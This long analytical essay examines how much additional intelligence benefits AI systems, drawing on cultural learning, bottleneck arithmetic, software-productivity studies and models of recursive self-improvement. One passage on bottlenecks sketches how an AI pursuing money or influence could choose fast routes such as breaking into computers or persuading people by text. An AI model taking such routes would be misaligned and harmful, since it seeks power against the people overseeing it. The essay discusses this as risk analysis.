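Here a is the chance of inventing the tool, f is the number of friends, and (1 − q/2)ᶠ is the chance that no friend passes it on. Since q is about 18 per cent for the Geniuses and 99.9 per cent for the Butterflies, far more Butterflies end up with the tool, even though each is a hundred times less likely to invent it.

Experiments comparing young children with apes support Henrich's emphasis on learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but were far better at copying a solution someone had shown them. The timing of human development also fits this view, since people had brains of roughly the present size long before anyone built a city.

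But culture needs a brain that can absorb it. Apes raised and taught by people have learned up to a few hundred signs or symbols, but none has learned a language as a child does. Children also eventually surpass apes at reasoning about space and quantity. Some change in the brain was evidently necessary, and Yudkowsky and Henrich mostly disagree about what it did. Yudkowsky thinks it improved individuals' ability to think, while Henrich thinks it mainly helped them learn from others.

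The accounts lead to different expectations about AI. If human abilities came mostly from individual thinking, one model somewhat above the human level could open up new fields, even working alone with existing knowledge. If they came mostly from culture, language models already have much of the benefit, because they learn from humanity's accumulated writing. A slightly better model would then add slightly more, and the larger gains would come from many systems building on each other's discoveries over time.

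Henrich's account is compatible with large gains from AI, because AI systems could be extreme Butterflies. A developer can run a million copies of a system and give each of them whatever any one has found, with no lifetime of teaching and no knowledge lost at death. In the formula, this amounts to a huge number of friends and near-certain copying, so even very rare inventions would spread everywhere. But people or AI systems still have to make and test each invention, and that may take as long as before.

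AlphaZero is a partial counterexample to Henrich, because it surpassed centuries of inherited chess knowledge without using any of it. But it had a perfect simulator and 44 million games to learn from, and few subjects provide those conditions. A fairer test would give a group of weaker models the same total computing budget as one stronger model, let the group share notes, and see whether the stronger model solves any problems that the group doesn't.

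### Whether people could follow

If machines acquire new kinds of ability, it is uncertain whether people could understand the results. Deutsch holds that people can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Chess and mathematics provide evidence about what people understand in practice.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players did not have. They compared the network's internal activity along its preferred line of play with its activity along worse lines, and extracted patterns that separated the two. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, a sign that the idea was teachable, and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, a sign that it was new.

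Four leading grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and tried a new set, on which all four did better. With four players and no comparison group, some of the gain could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle, but the study is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge, because the filter removed any ideas that were hard to teach, even to another network. The grandmasters also learned only to find certain moves, which is much less than playing at AlphaZero's level.

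In mathematics, people can often confirm a result without understanding it. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² share a colour. They showed that this is possible up to 7,824 and impossible once 7,825 is included. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes. Other programs can check it, but it is too long for anyone to read, and it doesn't explain why the colouring first fails at 7,825.

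The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 varies in how easily people can check it. Noah Smith describes an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns functions that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, such as x² + 3xy. The conjecture held that if a certain quantity, the Jacobian determinant, is the same non-zero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the function. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and if that counterexample is written out, anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output. A person could follow every step of that check without knowing how anyone would have thought of the example.

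Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. He says the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Since this is a commentator's report, the result remains a claim until mathematicians outside the company have checked the proof.

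That check is much easier for a Lean proof than for an ordinary proof of the same length. The computer verifies that each line follows from earlier ones, so people mainly need to confirm that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

Reading the original 17.4 million lines of the proof at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take about 23 years. Reading the shortened version, at 76,000 lines, would take a little over five weeks. Someone who read the shorter version might still not understand it, because formal proofs spell out details that mathematicians would skip, which can make the main idea hard to find. But if the reported figures are right, more than 99 per cent of the original length was unnecessary. A result that looks incomprehensible at first may only be badly written, and the systems that produce such results can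 also help to simplify them. Nobody knows whether every important proof can be shortened in this way. The Pythagorean triples proof suggests that some cannot, though a short argument may exist that nobody has found.

### Telling a new kind from a large difference of degree

If a qualitatively new capability is one that was out of reach at any practical cost, a tester can look for it by giving the weaker system more time, more attempts, more copies and the best tools available, and recording how much one success costs. If a government or large company would pay that much, the stronger system only does the same thing more cheaply. If the weaker system never succeeds, or success would cost more than anyone has, the ability is new for practical purposes.

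The 100-step example shows that whether a gain in reliability becomes a new ability can depend on the length of the task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If every attempt at a 100-step task cost that much, a system with 90 per cent reliability per step would spend about $6.3 million for one success, and a system with 99 per cent would spend about $460. That is a large difference of degree, but a rich attacker or drug company could pay it. At the same cost per attempt, one success at a 300-step task would cost the more reliable system about $3,400 and the less reliable one about $9 quadrillion, more than 70 times what the world economy produces in a year.

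Those figures assume that the system has to start again after every mistake. If something can check each step, the weaker system needs only about 333 attempted steps to complete 300, and the difference almost disappears. Two systems can therefore differ in kind when nobody can check the work along the way, but only in degree when someone can. The test also assumes that people can recognise a success, and a million attempts at a research plan are of little use to someone who can't pick out the good one.

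Zero Energy doesn't pass this test yet. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but a model with a one-in-ten chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 35 per cent of the time, and ten or twenty more attempts would cost little. Showing that GPT-6 Astra has a new kind of ability would require many more runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, with larger budgets.

Some people think the distinction between gains in degree and new kinds of ability matters little, because the consequences depend on what gets done and at what price. A company whose network has been broken into suffers the same harm even if an older model could have done it for $6 million. Small gains can also matter more than large ones. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that for a goal such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, while raising it further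 would matter much less.

Gains in degree are easier to predict than new kinds of ability. When a change is one of degree, the weaker system already succeeds occasionally or at high cost, so a careful observer can predict the ability. People get less warning of a new kind of ability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two models had solved it by the start of December.

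## What added ability achieves in the world

A simulated cyberattack takes place entirely inside computers, so an AI system that gets better at it can finish sooner. Most goals, however, require waiting for things outside the computer. Curing a disease takes good ideas, but also cells that grow at their own speed, patients willing to join a trial and officials who approve the result. The returns to intelligence depend on how much of the work involves such waiting.

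### Amodei's limiting factors

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks what an AI system could do in its first five to ten years if it were smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, thought 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and ran as millions of copies. He thinks it would not transform the world within days, but he rejects the view that it would add very little.

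He borrows his reasoning from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Something other than intelligence will similarly hold back a very intelligent system, and Amodei lists five candidates:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
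- Intrinsic complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and some error is irreducible however good the forecaster.
- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for poor reasons. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

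Amodei expects most of these limits to restrict intelligence heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, with only physical law staying fixed. For example, a capable system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, design a better particle accelerator or help reform clinical trials. He calls the speed and order of these changes the key question, and spends most of the essay trying to answer it for five areas, beginning with biology.

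### The bottleneck sum

Suppose a project takes ten years. Better thinking can speed up seven of them, and the other three consist of waiting for experiments. The overall gain is:

speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Here f is the share of the time that added intelligence cannot shorten, and s is how many times faster everything else becomes. Computer designers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share that cannot speed up | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
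|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If faster thinking cannot shorten 30 per cent of a ten-year project, the project will always take at least three years, which limits the speedup to about 3.3 times. Thinking ten times faster would already cut the project to 3.7 years, so any further increase in ability would save little more time.

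The calculation assumes that the project's design is fixed. Suppose the three years of waiting consist of twelve three-month experiments, done one after another. A better scientist might learn as much from four well-chosen experiments, which would cut the waiting to one year and raise the limit from 3.3 to 10. The gain could be larger in drug trials. If one candidate drug in ten passes a three-year trial, a company that tests them one at a time needs 30 years per success on average. If it chose candidates well enough that half passed, it would need six.

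The calculation also covers only the time one project takes, not how many projects can run at once. With enough laboratories, a million copies of an AI system could work on thousands of diseases during the same three years.

However, redesign also has slow steps. Before regulators accept tests on cells in place of tests on animals, someone has to show that the cell tests predict what happens in patients, which takes years of patient data. After a redesign, whichever step is then slowest limits further gains.

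Biology is Amodei's main case for high returns. He estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, come about once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers they could come at least ten times as often. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if at most a tenth of the time is fixed. Amodei's estimate partly avoids this limit because he thinks most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

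Amodei's evidence is that a small number of scientists make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. He adds that many discoveries came years later than they could have, and that they often began as small side projects without much money. The pattern of repeated success is suggestive, but a scientist who succeeds once also gets more funding, better equipment and stronger students, which make a second success more likely whatever their ability. As for delay, Amodei counts 25 years between the 1980s, when biologists first came across CRISPR in bacteria, and its use for editing genes. But nobody knew that it was an immune defence until the mid-2000s, when biologists could compare its sequences with a growing collection of virus genomes, so part of the delay was due to missing data.

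### Whether very high ability keeps paying off in people

Differences in ability between people offer some evidence about what more ability achieves. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, gives a reason to expect large effects on big projects. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. With five levels of planning and a doubling at each, a project would take 32 times as long. Ability should therefore matter most in complex and unfamiliar work, and least where something else sets the pace, as on an assembly line.

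The essay cites Darwin and Einstein as cases where talent mattered more than circumstances. Evidence for evolution had been widely available for centuries, and no observation of Einstein's time required general relativity, so without him physicists might have found it much later. Einstein is the better example, because Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently and sent his account to Darwin in 1858, before Darwin had published his own.

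Larger samples also suggest that greater ability helps in science even at very high levels, contrary to the popular idea that it stops mattering above some threshold. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed American children who scored in the top 1 per cent in mathematics at about the age of 13. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues found that, decades later, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have science doctorates, publications and patents. High scorers also get into better universities, which may account for part of the difference.

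The evidence on earnings is mixed. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) pooled four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, and found no level of ability above which having more stopped helping. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared average ability across income levels among 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a military entrance test. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

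Both findings can be true, because the first is about what clever people earn and the second is about how clever high earners are. Suppose each extra point of ability raises expected pay by the same percentage, but the very highest incomes come mostly from luck, family or being in the right company at the right time. Cleverer people would then earn more on average at every level of ability, but the highest earners would still not be the cleverest.

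In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use similar Swedish data, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, to argue that intelligence helps less in leadership than in technical work.

| Swedish men, by occupation | Average test score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
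| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Leaders' decisions play out over years and involve many other people, so their results are hard to predict. Barak and Edelman conclude that looking further ahead soon stops helping, as in weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones for several days and then lose their advantage. They expect AI engineers to outdo human engineers who lack AI tools, but they expect an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human one with AI advisers. If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability.

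The Swedish test can't show that, because the top score on its 1-to-9 scale is only two standard deviations above the mean. The table also shows that scores rise with company size. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) used the same test and found that the heads of Sweden's very largest companies scored about as well as doctors, and higher on a measure of personality. Leadership may reward a combination of traits, including intelligence.

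Barak and Edelman are right that boards and voters don't choose leaders mainly for their intellect. They find it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer chief executives, given how much companies already pay them. But the people a board can choose from differ only modestly in how much they can read, remember and compare, so we can infer little from data on them about a system that could read every email and contract in the company each morning. Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much in manipulating people, and compare it to talking a dog out of a bone. AI systems that later out-argued champion debaters by text are evidence against that, though their effects mostly faded within months.

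### Software that developers write and software that people use

Software is a good place to measure AI's effects because the tools are strong and each stage of the work leaves a record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

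The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete a task on their own. A commit is a batch of changes that a developer saves together, a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and a release is a finished version for users. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

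| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

Developers produced 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. Autonomous agents can't release software themselves, so the last row has no estimate for them.

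Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. With the values they fitted to the autocomplete data, a standard formula of this kind is:

output = (0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here x is how many times as much work arrives from the previous stage, with human effort unchanged. However large x becomes, no stage can increase its output by more than 59 per cent. Autocomplete made x about 3.3 for lines of code, and the formula gives 54 per cent more files changed, close to the measured 51 per cent. Applying it to the four remaining stages gives 9.1 per cent more releases. An unlimited supply of code would give 9.4 per cent, so on this model autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain in releases that producing code faster could bring.

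The model is a simplification, as Demirer and colleagues say, and two adjustable numbers will often fit five measurements well. But agents raised commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code, presumably because they also help directly with the later stages. Redesign would look like this in practice, with AI taking over more of the steps that used to limit its effect. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies should use smaller teams and put the freed resources into the end of the process.

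The study is observational, and developers may take up new tools when they are about to do more work anyway. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23 per cent more commits, far less than the 109 per cent increase for interactive agents. The count of releases gives a trivial update the same weight as a major one, and the study does not cover software that companies build only for themselves.

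Public use has changed even less than releases. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no more time and attention for apps than before. If the limit is attention, better coding tools alone won't remove it.

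### Novices in a laboratory

Physical work is a harder test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a well-stocked laboratory, but no instructions. Half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

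Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few people succeeded, a trial of this size would have missed the difference more than half the time even if AI had doubled the completion rate.

The partial results favour AI a little. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. More of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

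In the AI group's records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner, but their orders were right about as often as the other group's. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. Better models would probably fix the wrong sequences, but they would do less for a novice who lacks manual skill, unless they could watch and correct the work as it happened.

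A novice may gain less from AI than an expert because the novice can't tell good advice from bad. The trial didn't test how much the same models helped trained biologists, and models have improved a lot since mid-2025.

### Smith's case for large gains without much cleverer machines

Noah Smith takes seriously the possibility that people are already near the point where more individual intelligence brings little benefit. In Noahpinion, he describes three ways AI could still bring large gains.

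AI workers can be copied. The number of human minds depends on births, which are falling in most of the world, while a company can add AI workers by building data centres. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture land in any city. Robots would extend this to physical work, and since a distant data centre can control them, even a tiny robot could use a lot of computing power. But copies tend to fail at the same things, so a million copies of a system that can't do a task may do no better than one. The Second Thoughts essay adds that a million Einsteins on one project would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results.

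Another is collecting knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Smith says nobody could copy the process from a document, because it consists of many small tricks spread among many employees, some of whom don't know they use them. He suggests using cameras and sensors to record everything that workers and machines do, so an AI system could find the tricks and propose improvements.

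The factory would still have to try out each proposal. If it can test one change a week, it can test only 52 a year, however many the AI proposes. But the AI could raise the share that work. If that share rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the factory would gain about ten improvements a year instead of about three. Smith's example of the whole economy improving its processes five times faster therefore seems possible, but it would require either much better guesses than people make or simulations good enough to replace most of the tests.

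Smith's remaining idea is that some regularities are real and usable but too complex for anyone to state. He calls these "cloud laws". His example is language, where linguists spent decades looking for simple rules that would let a computer converse like a person, and then language models learned to converse from examples. He suggests that economics, turbulence and plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in fusion reactors) may work the same way. AlphaFold supports his idea, since it predicts protein shapes that no short formula gives.

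However, language models and AlphaFold both needed a great deal of data. Turbulence looks promising by this standard because engineers can simulate it or measure it in a wind tunnel as often as they like. Economics looks much less promising because there have been relatively few recessions, and before acting on a pattern in the records, a government would also need to know that it reflects a cause.

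### Why bottlenecks need not protect people

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence does not always turn directly into power. But in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that human intelligence also has many limits and still took people to the Moon. Humans and chimpanzees face the same physical laws, and their cells grow at about the same speed, yet these limits did not prevent a very large gap in what the two species can do.

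The comparison is a good argument against the view that bottlenecks rule out such a gap. It is weaker evidence about timing, because people with modern brains took well over 100,000 years to get from stone tools to rockets. Amodei's factors mostly concern time, so someone could agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how large the gap will become and with Amodei about how long it will take.

The average bottleneck may also matter less than the bottlenecks on the routes a system can choose. A system told to cure cancer has to deal with whatever slow steps cancer research contains. A system seeking money or influence, for itself or its user, could choose the route with the fewest slow steps, such as breaking into computers or persuading people by text. If only 1 per cent of such work could not be sped up, the bottleneck sum would allow a hundredfold speed-up. However, people can deliberately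 add slow steps to those routes. For example, a bank can require two employees to approve every large transfer in person, and an attacker's intelligence does little to shorten that step unless the attacker can fool or recruit the employees.

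## Whether AI improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion

Unlike drug development, AI research produces something that can help with the next round of research. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

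Good's argument does not justify "unquestionably." It shows that improvement could continue, but not that it would speed up. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, which designs one with 117.5. Every machine is better than its designer, but if each gain is half the size of the last, none will get past 120.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

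In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast Good's claim as a question of how much extra mental work a system gets back when it uses its mental work to improve minds, by adding computing power, speeding it up or finding better algorithms. He calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea of an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. Enrico Fermi's team reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at once, but a few arrive after a delay, and this reaction needed the delayed ones to keep going. If the prompt neutrons alone had given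 the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. Fermi could calculate k in advance because he understood neutrons, and nobody understands minds that well.

Yudkowsky sets out three positions. The most sceptical is that returns are logarithmic. If 1,000 units of mental work bring a gain of 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting that gain raises the figure to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. A middle position, which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, treats AI systems as additional workers in an economy that already reinvests its gains. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the world economy doubled somewhere between once a month and once a year. Yudkowsky's own position is that an AI system could reinvest its gains so quickly, and with such high returns, that it would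 leave human growth rates far behind.

Yudkowsky's evidence for large returns starts with human evolution. In what is, by his own account, a heavily simplified summary, our ancestors' brains grew from 450 to 900 cubic centimetres in two million years, and then to 1,350 in somewhat less time. If each gain had needed ten times as much evolutionary effort as the last, the later one should have taken far longer. However, early humans did not design their own brains, so this history is weak evidence about a feedback loop. At most, it suggests that returns on evolutionary effort were not collapsing between the ape and human levels.

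He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent, so he expects its growth to be steeper than anything in human history.

### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard formula for research that makes the question more precise:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

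Here A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. L is the amount of research labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is 1, the same team adds the same amount to A every year, so A grows by a smaller percentage each time.

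Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L gives dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β), and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The table uses β = 1 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes one year.

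| λ | r | Growth rate after a thousandfold gain in A | Time to reach that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 times faster | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | unchanged | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 times slower | 20 years |

A small difference in λ determines whether the process accelerates or fades. But a λ above 1 is unusual, because it would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. A more realistic way to get r = 1.2 is λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Although r shows whether growth accelerates, how sharply it does so depends on the difference between λ and β. With these values, the growth rate doubles only after a thousandfold gain.

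In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. In the model, the company ends up with vastly more AI researchers, but none cleverer than the first. Ord treats the model as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves cleverer.

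Felten expected much lower returns. In a post for Princeton CITP, he suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only a steady rise in ratings. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows about as fast as T log T, where T is time. Getting from 1,000 to a million would then take about 440 times as long as getting from 2 to 1,000, whereas under exponential growth the two would take about the same time. Because a logarithm rises more slowly than any power, this corresponds to a λ of almost zero.

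Felten claimed only that machine design could plausibly work this way, and that this was enough to put the burden of proof on Good. Progress in AI software since then counts against him, at least on efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Logarithmic returns wouldn't produce that, even with the rapid growth in the number of researchers. Felten could still be right about intelligence itself, because each gain in efficiency may add less ability than the last.

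### Chollet's objection

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, disputed the assumption that a mind can improve in isolation. He argued that intelligence is part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. He also argued that science already improves itself by building its own tools, yet its progress has been roughly linear while the resources spent on it have grown exponentially.

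In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky answered the octopus example by comparing two ways of forecasting coin tosses. One always gives heads a 73 per cent chance. The other starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so it makes the same first forecast, but it updates with every toss. If the coin really lands heads 7 per cent of the time, the second forecast will fall to about 13 per cent after a thousand tosses and keep improving. A brain may likewise start with strong expectations about its body and still be able to learn a different one. People have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them to do.

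He thinks the children prove little because human children have nearly always grown up among other people. Evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could do without company, so its not doing so isn't evidence that nobody could build one. AlphaGo Zero, his example of a mind that needed no culture, supports him only for the parts of AI research where feedback is as quick and reliable as it is in Go.

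The computer scientist Boaz Barak partly agreed with Chollet. He accepted that people who changed history seldom did so through intelligence alone, and mentioned William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. But he thought science was accelerating, because computer simulations help physicists and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He added that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough.

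Whether science is accelerating depends on what one counts, but the formula suggests that Chollet's argument fails even if he is right about the facts. Better physics doesn't produce proportionally more physicists, because their number depends on births, schools and budgets. So in human science L isn't tied to A, and the feedback loop that Good's argument depends on is mostly missing. The history of science is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, which β measures, but it can't show what happens when each improvement immediately supplies more researchers.

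### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly against the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind. He says that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He doubts it because good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, chips and energy are limited, and large increases in computing power have brought only modest gains on tasks such as chess.

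Some of his evidence comes from a study of computer chips by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling chip density at the usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

That figure shows that ideas got harder to find, but not that r was below 1. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings. Over the same four decades, chip density doubled about every two years, or more than 21 times. So density doubled about five times for each doubling in research effort, which means r was about 5. If AI researchers had been running on those chips, and better chips had supplied more of them at once, the extra labour would have far outweighed the growing difficulty. But better chips could not have supplied more researchers at once, because new designs have to wait for factories. Thorstad's argument about slow steps is therefore stronger than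 the one about harder ideas, at least for chips.

Modest gains in ability per unit of computing power would not stop a labour explosion, because the loop needs only more AI researchers of the same ability, and the number a company can run rises in proportion to efficiency. Such modest gains might, however, stop the labour explosion from becoming an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. For AI progress to accelerate until AI was far beyond people, r would have to stay above 1 through many doublings, and estimates from the past decade can't show that it would. His critique is weaker against a shorter burst, such as ten years of progress in one, which would still be alarming.

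### Estimates of the returns

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is a joint assessment of the evidence by 22 researchers, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It defines an explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its main evidence on r comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9.

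Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half if r stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research and nothing else slowed progress. They describe the data as limited and the models as stylised. The estimates of r also come from a period when people did most of the research, and millions of AI researchers might duplicate more of one another's work than a few thousand people did.

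Researchers at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, have tried to turn such estimates into forecasts. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that automated AI research had about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Davidson is also one of the joint assessment's 22 authors, so the two sources are not fully independent.

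Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from today's partly automated research is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more people or computers. They measure ability with Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. In the historical data, tripling software efficiency has corresponded to a gain of about seven points on the index. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort brings an equal percentage increase in software efficiency, because both have been roughly tripling each year. For the feedback to sustain itself, a seven-point gain must therefore triple research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15 per cent.

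The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies could not clearly show that AI helped programmers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even if the estimate were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9 per cent per point. Seven points would then not quite double research effort, but the loop needs it to triple.

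A loop below the threshold can still have a large effect. At 9 per cent per point, each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain about 56 per cent as large, and so on. The total approaches about 2.3 times the original gain and goes no higher, like the machines that never get past 120.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the threshold changes with the estimate used if the other inputs stay the same.

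| Assumed improvement in software efficiency per year | Gain in research effort needed per index point | Would 9% per point be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | no |
| 3.5 times | 14% | no |
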